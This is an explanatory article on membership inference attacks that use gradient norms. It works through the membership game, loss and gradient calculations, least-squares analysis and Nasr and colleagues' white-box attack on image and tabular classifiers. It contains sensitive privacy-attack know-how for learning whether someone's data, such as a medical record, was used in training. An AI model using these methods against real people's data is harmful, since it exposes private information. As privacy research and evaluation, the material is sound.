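# Gradient norms as white-box membership signals in neural networks and large language models

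## Membership inference and the gradient of a single example

A membership inference attack is a way to work out whether a particular piece of data was in a machine-learning model's training set. The attacker has the piece of data, such as a patient's record or a paragraph of text, and some access to the finished model, but not the list of examples it was trained on. Examples on that list are members, and all others are non-members. The idea predates its use on neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to work on genomic data by Homer and colleagues. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to models of the kind that Google and Amazon let customers train on their own data.

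Most attacks use the model's outputs. An attacker with the model's weights can also compute a gradient norm, which measures how strongly one example would change those weights if training continued. Members tend to have smaller gradient norms than non-members, so the norm is a possible sign of membership.

The oldest concern about membership inference involves medical records. If researchers train a model on the records of people with a certain disease, then learning that someone's record was in the training set can reveal that person's diagnosis, as Shokri and colleagues pointed out. Membership inference has since become a routine privacy test. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) lists it among the attacks a developer might test against before telling a regulator that a model is anonymous. The opinion adds that passing is evidence of resistance only to the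 attacks tested.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that the privacy worry is overblown. They say that a training set covering only part of a population leaves room for doubt about any one person's attributes, and that membership is trivial when the set covers everyone. This is a fair objection to claims about what an outsider learns about a person, but it has much less force when the dispute is about membership itself.

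Copyright disputes are an obvious use for membership inference. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging infringement by generative AI. Developers seldom publish their training sets, so a rights holder may look for evidence in the model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference cannot supply such a "training data proof" for a commercial model, because nobody can bound its false positive rate there. Even a sound proof that a work was in the training set would not settle whether the weights contain a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where someone can easily extract the work.

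Membership tests also have a more mundane use, checking whether a model was trained on the questions in an evaluation. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that wants to run a new evaluation on an old model. A good membership test would save the company from searching an enormous archive of web text.

### The membership game

To compare attacks, researchers need a precise version of the question. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, wrote it down as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

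1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some distribution of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example at random from the training set; on tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the same distribution.
3. The attacker receives the example and access to the model.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer is right.

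Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, also require the fresh example to lie outside the training set. This requirement makes little difference when the pool of data is large and varied.

Random guessing is right half the time, so Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of being right, minus one. This equals the share of members the attacker labels as members minus the share of non-members it labels as members. An attacker that labels 60% of members and 45% of non-members as members has an advantage of 0.15 and is right 57.5% of the time.

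Step 2 draws the example from the same distribution whichever way the coin falls, so an attacker who never uses the model cannot beat 50%. Any advantage has to come from the model. If the challenger instead took members from old news articles and non-members from recent ones, an attacker could win by reading the dates, and the score would not measure what the model retained.

### Loss, gradient and gradient norm

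A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and large models have billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct category. It is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

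A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a text adds up the same quantity over all the tokens. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$,

$$\ell(\theta, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A language model's loss on a text is the sum, over its tokens, of the negative log of the probability the model gives to each token after reading all the tokens before it. If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 (natural logarithms), and the loss is 4.16. A longer text will usually have a larger loss because it has more terms, so anyone comparing texts of different lengths has to divide each loss by the number of tokens or cut the texts to the same length.

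The gradient holds one number for each weight, a derivative that describes how the loss would change if that weight changed a little. If the derivative for some weight is 2, then raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives together, because nudging billions of weights one at a time would be impractical. It runs the example forward through the network to get the loss, then works backwards layer by layer using the chain rule.

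Training is mostly a repetition of this. In gradient descent the computer takes a small batch $B$ of training examples, adds up their gradients, and moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \sum_{x \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x)$ is the gradient on the example $x$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is a small constant that scales the step.

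An attacker can compute the gradient of the finished model's loss on a single example, as in training, but without updating the weights. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) describes this per-example gradient as how much, and in which direction, each parameter would have to change to fit the model to that record.

For a model with a billion weights, the per-example gradient is a list of a billion numbers. A norm summarizes the size of that list as one number, and three norms are in common use. Suppose a model had only three weights and the per-example gradient were (3, −4, 12).

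- The L1 norm adds up the absolute values: 3 + 4 + 12 = 19.
- The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares: √(9 + 16 + 144) = √169 = 13.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value: 12.

The choice of norm can matter. The gradients (3, −4, 12) and (6, 6, 7) both have an L1 norm of 19, but the first has an L2 norm of 13 and an L-infinity norm of 12, while the second has 11 and 7 because no entry is much larger than the others. All three norms discard direction. The gradient (−3, 4, −12) has the same norms as (3, −4, 12), although it would move every weight the opposite way.

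### What the attacker can see

Whether an attacker can do this depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or its loss on a text of the attacker's choosing. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the full logits, which are the raw scores for every possible next token before the model converts them into probabilities. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute anything that follows from them, including gradients.

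Papers differ on what counts as black-box access. Wang and colleagues count the loss as black-box information. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) uses "black-box" only for an attacker who sees just the generated text, and classifies per-token logits as "gray-box". A "black-box" result in one paper may therefore depend on access that another paper's definition excludes.

Gradient attacks need white-box access to the model, or gradients supplied by someone who has it. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) says such access is rarely realistic for commercial language-model services, which keep their weights on their own servers. It is realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for developers or auditors inside the company. The EDPB tells regulators that an assessment of anonymity should consider direct access to the model, and that a publicly available model may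 need a different level of testing from one that only employees can access.

### Ways to attack

The simplest attack, called the loss attack, uses the loss alone and goes back to Yeom and colleagues. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker calls an example a member if its loss falls below a chosen threshold. According to NIST, a common threshold is the model's average loss on its training examples.

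Yeom and colleagues also analysed a variant of this attack for a loss that never exceeds a bound $B$. The attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by $B$. They proved that its advantage is exactly the gap between the average loss on new data and on training data, divided by $B$. For a classifier with a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the advantage equals the gap in accuracy. If a model gets 100% of its training examples right and 92% of new ones, the attacker has an advantage of 0.08, so it guesses correctly in 54% of rounds. Overfitting (doing much better on training data than on new data) is therefore enough to leak membership. The same paper also constructs models that generalise well and still leak membership, so overfitting is not necessary.

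A single loss threshold can mislead because some texts are easier to predict than others. Almost every language model will have a low loss on a standard software licence, whether or not that particular copy was in its training data, and a page of random serial numbers may keep a high loss even after the model has trained on it. The attacker therefore wants to know whether the loss is low relative to the difficulty of the text.

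Reference models can show how a model's outputs differ between examples it was trained on and examples it wasn't. Shokri and colleagues, who called them shadow models, trained several models meant to behave like the target on data of the same kind. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could label its outputs "in" or "out" and train a classifier to tell the two apart. They then applied the classifier to the target's outputs. Against models trained on 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. Later attacks, such as the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, use reference models to compare each example's loss with the loss expected for that example.

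Reference models for a large language model take a lot of compute to train, because each one is itself a large language model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and settled on 128 reference models for each attack. Few attackers would have the compute to do even this. When the target had been trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to its size, which is common practice, the likelihood-ratio attack did better than chance but only moderately well.

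A supervised attack gets its labels more easily, because the attacker already knows that some examples are members of the target's training set and that others are not. The attacker trains a classifier on these examples, then applies it to unknown ones. The classifier can take any measurement as input, from the loss to a long list of gradient norms. Wang and colleagues assume 10,000 known members and 10,000 known non-members. They argue that members are not hard to guess, since many language models train on Wikipedia, but concede that non-members can be harder to find. The classifier will learn any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to the model, so a supervised attack depends even more than other attacks on the game's rule that members and non-members come from the same distribution.

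### How to score an attack

Nearly all of these attacks give each example a score, where a higher score is stronger evidence of membership, and let the user choose the threshold above which an example is called a member. The true positive rate (TPR) at a given threshold is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

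The AUC (area under the curve) is a convenient summary of performance over all thresholds, but it can be badly misleading. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, 100 of the non-members are boilerplate and get the highest scores. The 1,000 members come next, followed by the other 900 non-members. A random member outscores a random non-member nine times out of ten, so the AUC is 0.9, which looks excellent. But if the attacker labels only the 100 top-scoring texts as members, every label is wrong. The attacker has to mislabel all 100 boilerplate texts before identifying a single member, so the TPR is zero at an FPR of 1% or 5%.

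Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on a carefully trained image classifier whose training and test accuracy differed by only 8 percentage points. The attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the evidence for membership should have been strongest, it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. But it was always right about the 1% of images with the highest loss, so it worked well as a detector of *non*-members.

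An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty, and guesses about the rest, has an AUC barely above 0.5, even though it completely breaches the privacy of those few people. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low fixed false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and many later papers do so.

How low the FPR has to be depends on how rare members are. Jebreel and colleagues use a formula for precision, the share of accusations that are correct, in which $p$ is the fraction of members among the examples under test:

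$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

When one example in ten is a member, a precision of at least 95% requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR. At an FPR of 1%, even an attack that found every member would have a precision of only about 92%.

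## Why training examples tend to have smaller gradients

The usual explanation for members' small gradients is that training pushes them towards zero. Gradient descent keeps changing the weights until no small step would lower the loss on the training set, which requires the gradient of that loss to be zero. The model never trained on the non-members, so nothing has pushed their gradients towards zero.

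Nasr and colleagues, who measured smaller gradients on training examples than on other examples in image classifiers, argue that training pushes the gradient over the whole training set towards zero, and so pushes the gradient on each record towards zero. Song, Zhang and colleagues reason similarly in *Optimization and Robustness-Informed Membership Inference Attacks for LLMs*, where they expect smaller norms on training data "due to optimization dynamics". The conclusion does not follow, because the gradient over the whole training set is an average, and vectors can average to zero when none of them is zero. Wang and colleagues concede that the argument is "only a loose motivation" for their attack.

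### Average gradients and single gradients

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $w$ for every example. The loss on an example with value $y$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, so the gradient is $w-y$. If the training set contains the values 1, 2 and 6, the average loss is lowest when $w$ is their mean, 3, and the three gradients are 2, 1 and −3. The gradients must sum to zero at this minimum, but none of them is zero. A non-member with the value 3 would have a gradient of zero, so an attacker who identifies the example with the smallest gradient norm as a member would be wrong.

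Training has still shrunk the gradient on every member. Without the 6 in the training set, the best weight would have been 1.5, and the gradient on 6 would have had size 4.5 instead of 3. Leaving out only the 1 would have given it a gradient of size 3 instead of 2, and leaving out only the 2 would have given it 1.5 instead of 1. Including an example moves the best weight towards it, which here cuts the gradient on that example by a third.

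This is a better reason to expect small gradients on members, but it compares the same example's gradient in two models, one trained on that example and one not. An attacker with one model can only compare the gradients of different examples, which differ for many reasons besides membership.

Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* that training examples should have smaller gradient norms on average, because a trained model fits them better and gradient descent would take larger steps on unseen examples. They assume a convex loss, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, but acknowledge that complex neural networks do not have one.

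The usual argument works exactly in one case, called interpolation. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) defines interpolation as the existence of one setting of the weights that minimises the loss on every training example. For convex, differentiable losses, according to *Localize, Restart, Accelerate* (2026), this is equivalent to a zero gradient on every example at that setting. The one-weight model can't interpolate 1, 2 and 6, but a model with a separate weight for each value could.

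Interpolation is a realistic assumption for some neural networks. The *Handbook* cites experiments in which deep networks with far more parameters than training examples reached zero training loss. *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) uses the assumption to explain why such networks train quickly. If every example's gradient is zero at the solution, the gradient of any small batch is also zero, and gradient descent can converge there without reducing its step size.

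With the log loss that classifiers and language models use, the gradients of training examples get close to zero but don't reach it, because the loss would be zero only if the model gave the right answer a probability of exactly 1. Some training sets also make a perfect fit impossible. If two training texts begin with the same ten words and differ in the eleventh, a language model minimizes its average loss on the pair by giving each continuation a probability of one half. Both texts then keep a sizeable gradient at that word, however long training lasts.

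### How large the gap is in least squares

Between the one-weight model and perfect interpolation, the size of the gap depends on how much freedom the model has to fit each example. Linear regression is simple enough to work this out. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each with $p$ input features, and the target is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance $s$. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the total of $\tfrac12 r^2$, where the residual $r$ is the target minus the prediction. On an example with feature vector $x$, the gradient is $-r\,x$, so its L2 norm is

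$$\|\nabla \ell\| = |r|\cdot\|x\|,$$

the size of the residual times the length of the input.

With $p$ weights to adjust, the model absorbs a share $p/n$ of the noise in its training data, so the average squared residual of a member is smaller than the noise itself. A non-member has its full noise, plus an error caused by the noise that the model absorbed. For features with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and $p$ less than $n-1$, the expected values are

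$$\text{members: } s\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right), \qquad \text{non-members: } s\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

The AUC follows from these if the noise is Gaussian too and all inputs have nearly the same length, which is reasonable when there are many independent features. The attacker then only has to compare the sizes of two residuals, one from a member and one from a non-member. Divide each residual by its own standard deviation and plot the pair of sizes as a point in a quarter-plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the probability that the member has the smaller residual is an angle divided by 90 degrees:

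$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{non-member}}}{\sigma_{\text{member}}}\right),$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation of the residuals. If the two are equal, the angle is 45 degrees and the AUC is 0.5.

| Training examples | Features | Squared residual, members | Squared residual, non-members | Ratio of standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
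| 1,000 | 100 | 0.90 s | 1.11 s | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.10 s | 10.1 s | 10.0 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.9999 s | 1.0001 s | 1.0001 | 0.50 |

The amount of noise cancels out of the AUC, which depends on the number of features per training example, $p/n$, because the ratio of standard deviations is very nearly $1/(1-p/n)$. All three models are at an exact minimum of their training loss, where the average gradient is exactly zero, so the usual argument applies equally well to each. Yet an attacker would do very well against one and no better than guessing against another.

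Yeom and colleagues give a formula for converting the same ratios into an attacker's success rate. The attacker knows both standard deviations and calls an example a member when its residual is more likely under the members' distribution. With 100 features and 1,000 examples, the attacker would have an advantage of about 0.05 and guess correctly in 53% of rounds. With 900 features, the advantage would rise to about 0.80 and the attacker would be correct in 90% of rounds.

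Once there are at least as many features as examples, least squares can fit every training example exactly, so the loss gradient on each one is zero. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, point out that an attacker who can see the loss can then separate members from non-members perfectly by checking whether it is zero. They study the harder case where the attacker sees the model's prediction but not the true answer, and prove that an optimal attacker's advantage still approaches 1 as the number of parameters becomes much larger than the number of examples.

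Ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevents a perfect fit to the training data but doesn't always protect members. In *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020), a stronger penalty reduced the attacker's advantage in a regression with 10 examples and 5 features. But Tan and colleagues prove that with more parameters than examples, a stronger penalty makes their attacker more successful. That attacker has no access to residuals, so the result doesn't contradict the simple account of residuals, but it does show that reducing the leak through residuals can leave membership exposed in other ways.

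These formulas cannot be applied to a neural network simply by substituting its parameter count, because training may stop long before the minimum and many parameters may have much the same effect. The least-squares result is mainly useful as a warning that we can infer little about the size of the gap from the fact that a model has converged.

### The gradient in a classifier's last layer

In least squares, the gradient norm is the prediction error times the length of the input. The last layer of a classifier has nearly the same formula. Earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers $h$, the features. The last layer multiplies $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get one score, or logit, for each class, $z = Wh$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the correct class is $y$, the loss is

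$$\ell = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Raising the score of class $k$ changes the second term at a rate equal to the probability of class $k$. For the correct class, the first term subtracts 1 from this. So the derivatives with respect to the scores are $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{e}_y$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is now the list of class probabilities and $\mathbf{e}_y$ is a list with 1 in the correct position and 0 everywhere else. Each score is a weighted sum of the features, so the chain rule multiplies these derivatives by the features:

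$$\nabla_W\,\ell = (\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{e}_y)\,h^{\top}, \qquad \|\nabla_W\,\ell\|_2 = \|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{e}_y\|_2\cdot\|h\|_2.$$

The error part of this norm depends almost entirely on the loss $\ell$. If the model gives the correct class probability $q$, then $q = e^{-\ell}$, and the wrong classes share the remaining $1-q$. The L1 norm of the error is $2(1-q)$, its L-infinity norm is $1-q$, and its L2 norm lies between $1-q$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-q)$. If all examples had features of the same length, ranking them by the L1 or L-infinity norm of this layer's gradient would give the same order as ranking them by loss, and therefore the same AUC.

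The L2 norm adds a little information beyond the loss, because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If a single wrong class has the other 0.5, the error has an L2 norm of 0.71. If fifty wrong classes have 0.01 each, the norm is 0.50. The gradient norm also depends on the length of $h$, which cannot be determined from the loss, but many language models rescale the features just before the last layer, so this length may not vary much.

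The loss and $1-q$ also differ in scale. They are almost equal when the loss is small (at a loss of 0.01, both are about 0.01), but $1-q$ levels off as the loss grows. When the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, $1-q$ rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. This doesn't change the ranking for a single prediction, but a text contains many predictions, and its last-layer gradient is the sum of one term per token. Each term is at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the token's feature vector, while a token's contribution to the loss has no limit. One very unlikely token can therefore dominate a text's loss more easily than it can dominate this gradient.

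The gradient terms for different tokens can also reinforce or cancel each other, depending on their directions, so two texts with the same loss at every token can have different gradient norms. The formula does not imply that members and non-members differ in how much their terms reinforce or cancel.

Gradients in earlier layers are more complicated, but backpropagation computes them from the same error $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{e}_y$, multiplied by the effect of each weight on the scores. A confident, correct prediction therefore makes the gradient small throughout the network, unless the scores are extremely sensitive to some of the weights. This happens whether or not the example was in the training set.

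### Training in one pass

Developers often train large language models on each text only once, so the model gets few chances to fit any particular text. In plain gradient descent, the step size $\eta$ commonly multiplies the average gradient of a batch of $B$ examples. An example with gradient $g$ then contributes $-(\eta/B)\,g$ to the change in the weights.

Moving the weights changes the gradient, at a rate given by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on that example. The example's new gradient is approximately

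$$g_{\text{new}} \approx g - \frac{\eta}{B}\,Hg.$$

To a first approximation, its norm shrinks by the fraction

$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{B}, \qquad \text{where}\quad \lambda = \frac{g^{\top}Hg}{\|g\|^2}$$

is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the gradient. Least squares confirms this. There the curvature is the squared length of the input, and the update multiplies the residual by exactly $1-\eta\|x\|^2/B$, if the effect of the other examples in the batch is left out.

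Suppose $\eta\lambda$ is 1 and the batch has 1,000 examples. One update then shrinks an example's gradient norm by 0.1%. If norms across texts follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is half the mean, this reduction for members gives an AUC of about 0.5006, which no realistic test would distinguish from guessing. A hundred passes over the same data would shrink the norm by nearly 10% if nothing interfered.

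Later updates obscure this small change, because thousands of other batches move the weights in ways unrelated to the example and make its gradient larger or smaller. Batches with similar features can also undo the change by moving the same weights back toward values that fit the data as a whole. An example with unusual features keeps more of its effect, since few later examples move the weights in the same directions. The estimate is rough for real language models, because their optimisers rescale the gradient separately for each weight. A much larger curvature would make one update matter more.

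The estimate fits results from models trained this way. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a large text collection called the Pile. The attacks performed poorly, which they attribute partly to the combination of a large dataset and few training iterations. Hayes and colleagues had moderate success after a single pass, so the trace is not always zero. But their reference models gave them an expected loss for each example, which removes most of the variation that would otherwise hide such a small effect.

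### Easy examples and hard ones

Differences in difficulty cause much of that variation. In the earlier regression with 100 features and 1,000 examples, half of all examples could be easy, with a noise variance of 0.01, and half hard, with a noise variance of 1. A random easy non-member would then have a smaller residual than a random hard member about 83% of the time. Training still moves the model's prediction towards the hard member's target, but the noise in that target is far larger than the movement.

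Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, found something similar in image classifiers. They conclude that, in general, the models behaved clearly differently on correctly classified and misclassified images, but not on members and non-members. They gave the attacker the weights and the membership status of up to 80% of the images, trained a logistic regression on seven summary statistics of the gradient, including its L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and tested correctly classified and misclassified images separately. On correctly classified ImageNet images, attacks using the weight gradient were right 49% of the time for one model and 53% for another, which is no better than guessing given how much the results varied.

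Two of their results show why a good fit to the training data isn't enough for an attack. Small gradients on members help an attacker only if the gradients on non-members are larger. DenseNet classified 100% of its training images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and 99.98% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The same kind of gradient attack, again on correctly classified images, was right 55% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CIFAR-100. The two models fit their members about equally well, but on test images that it classified correctly, the CIFAR-10 model had an average confidence of 98.8%, compared with 94.7% for the CIFAR-100 model.

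A wrong label can raise or lower the gradient norm. Suppose a training photo of a cat has the label "dog". If the model has learned what cats look like and gives "dog" a probability of 0.02, the last-layer error is close to its maximum, and this member looks like a non-member. If the model has instead memorised the label, the gradient is small. That would be strong evidence of membership, because a model that had never seen the photo would be unlikely to call it a dog. Huang and colleagues trained a model on part of Food-101, a collection of food photos whose makers deliberately left some wrong labels in the training images. The model reached 99.8% accuracy on its training images and 83.7% on the others, so it had probably memorised many of the wrong labels.

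Difficulty is as much of a problem in text. *In-Context Probing for Membership* (2025) criticises existing attacks on fine-tuned language models for relying on raw loss or confidence, which depend strongly on the difficulty of each sample. Gradient norms have the same problem because they depend on the prediction error. A standard software licence tends to have a small gradient and a page of serial numbers a large one, whether or not the model trained on them.

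Rare words also make the comparison noisier. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) models the signal from memorisation as small, fairly frequent drops in a text's loss. Rare domain-specific tokens, which make up around 2% of a text, add extreme loss values in members and non-members alike. Averaging over the text does not remove these extremes, because there are too few for the average to stabilise. The cap on each token's last-layer gradient should reduce this effect, but a text full of unfamiliar names will still tend to have a larger norm than one made of stock phrases.

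The length of a text affects its gradient norm even when difficulty stays the same. If the attacker averages the loss over tokens, the gradient is an average of one vector per token. When those vectors have similar lengths and unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the norm falls with the square root of the number of tokens. A 400-token text would then have half the norm of a 100-token text, or twice the norm if the attacker summed the loss instead. If the members are short and the non-members long, this choice could therefore determine which group has the larger norms.

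When members and non-members are the same length, longer texts can help the attacker, because many weak signals add up. In least squares with 100 training examples per feature, a single residual gives an AUC of 0.503. Averaging the squared residuals of 1,000 examples that are either all members or all non-members raises the AUC to about 0.62, if the noise level is the same everywhere. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) reports that attacks on language models generally perform better on longer texts. But the gain in the regression comes from detecting a 2% difference in the average squared residual, and real texts differ in difficulty by far more than that. The same paper reports that the best threshold for separating members from non-members shifts with the subject area and the size of the model, so a threshold that works on encyclopedia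 articles may fail on computer code.

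## The first white-box attacks that used gradients

Researchers began using gradients to test membership in 2018, at first on text models that several parties train together. Such a model keeps a list of weights for each word, called the word's embedding, and the gradient on an embedding is zero unless the word appears in the batch. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues used these gradients to identify the words in other participants' batches, then checked whether those words included every word of a given text. The method needs very small batches and participants who share an update after each one.

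Nasr and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on neural networks in general. They posted theirs in 2018 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2019. Black-box attacks worked best against overfitted models, and Nasr and colleagues hoped that access to the weights would let them also attack models that generalise well.

The researchers first took the existing kind of attack, which uses a model's final output, and gave it the outputs of the inner layers too. This didn't help. Against AlexNet, an image classifier, the attack was right 74.6% of the time using the last layer, 72.9% using the third-to-last, and 74.6% using the last three together. They concluded that early layers pick up simple features that generalise well, and that the final output already contains any information the earlier layers leak.

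The first white-box attacks that used gradients were based on the idea that a gradient is unlikely to behave the same way on members and non-members, even if the model's predictions do, because the gradient has millions of entries and the model has far fewer training examples. This is more of a hunch than a proof, since backpropagation computes all of those entries from one short list of prediction errors.

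### How the attack works

The attack is itself a neural network that learns to tell members from non-members. For each example, the attacker:

1. runs the example forward through the target model and keeps the output of each layer, the final prediction and the loss;
2. runs backpropagation to get the gradient of the loss for each layer's weights;
3. feeds each of these quantities, and the correct label, into its own small network, which reduces it to a short list of numbers;
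4. joins the lists and feeds them into a final network, the encoder, which returns a single score.

The small networks that take outputs, loss and label as input have two fully connected layers. Those that take gradients begin with a convolutional layer, which slides 1,000 filters along the gradient. When the gradient comes from a fully connected layer of the target model, each filter covers all the weights that feed one unit and can detect patterns among them. Nasr and colleagues processed each layer's gradient separately because some layers leak more than others, and because a divided network can be trained on fewer known examples.

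This attack uses the gradient itself, including the signs, and doesn't need to compute a norm. The paper uses norms to explain why the attack works and as part of a version that needs no labels.

The main version is a supervised attack that needs many examples labeled as members or non-members. The CIFAR-100 target was trained on 50,000 images. The attacker already knew that 25,000 of these were members and that 5,000 other images were non-members. The test used another 5,000 of each. In *Stolen Memories* (2019), Leino and Fredrikson object that an attacker with as much as half the training data is unusually strong.

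The attack was nearly as accurate with far fewer known members. With 10,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, it was right 73.2% of the time against AlexNet, compared with 75.1% for the full set. The number of non-members seems to have limited accuracy more than the number of members. Adding 3,000 non-members to a set of 15,000 members and 2,000 non-members raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and then adding 10,000 members raised it by only 0.3.

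### Outputs against gradients

Nasr and colleagues attacked five models. Three were published CIFAR-100 classifiers that other people had trained, using the AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet architectures. The team trained the other two. The Purchase100 model sorts shoppers into 100 styles based on which of 600 products they bought, and the Texas100 model predicts a patient's main procedure from a hospital discharge record.

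| Target model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack on outputs (black-box) | Attack on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99% | 44% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 89% | 73% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% | 82% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas100 | 81.6% | 52% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 | 100% | 80% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Gradients did better every time, but the gain varied a lot. For AlexNet it was 0.9 points, which is not much more than the noise, since an accuracy near 75% measured on 10,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

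Nasr and colleagues' most prominent result was against DenseNet, where their white-box attack reached 74.3% accuracy. Their introduction gives the black-box accuracy as 54.5%, barely better than guessing, so gradients seem to add 19.8 points. But their results table gives it as 67.7%, which reduces the gain to 6.6 points. The table is more believable, because Rezaei and Liu reached 66.7% on a DenseNet from the same public collection using only the model's confidence values.

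Some of these attacks are weak baselines because they are less accurate than a simple rule that calls an example a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. By Yeom and colleagues' formula, the rule's advantage is the gap between training and test accuracy. For AlexNet that gap is 55 points, so the rule would be right 77.5% of the time, more often than either attack in the table. (Rezaei and Liu measured a training accuracy of only 92% for an AlexNet from the same collection, which would lower the rule's accuracy to about 74%.) For Texas100, the rule would be right 64.8% of the time, more often than the black-box attack.

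Song and Mittal tried better black-box baselines in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020). They used a shadow model to choose a confidence threshold for each class, and called an example a member if the target model's confidence in the correct label exceeded that threshold. This attack was right 73.7% of the time against the DenseNet and 67.8% against the Texas100 model, both within 0.6 points of the gradient attack. So most of the apparent benefit of gradients on those two models came from comparing them with black-box attacks that used the outputs poorly. On Purchase100, the gradient attack still beat the best black-box attack by 5.8 points.

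The Texas100 figures have another problem. Nasr and colleagues report that the target model was trained on 10,000 records, that the attacker already had 5,000 of them, and that the test included 10,000 members. Only 5,000 members would have been left to test on. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the test included members used to train the attack, which would have inflated its accuracy.

### What the norms showed

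Most of the direct evidence about gradient norms is in plots. Nasr and colleagues tracked the norm of the last layer's gradient during training of the Purchase100 model. The members' norms fell from one epoch (a full pass over the training data) to the next, while the non-members' norms did not. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the two groups separate as training proceeds. If the members had been easier examples, some of the gap would have been there from the start.

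Nasr and colleagues also plotted the distributions of last-layer gradient norms in the three published image classifiers. The distributions for members and non-members overlapped less for DenseNet than for ResNet, and the gradient attack was right 74.3% of the time against DenseNet and 64.3% against ResNet. The two models had similar gaps between training and test accuracy, 18 and 16 points. They infer that this gap is the wrong measure of leakage to a white-box attacker, and suggest that DenseNet memorises more because it has 25.6 million parameters to ResNet's 1.7 million.

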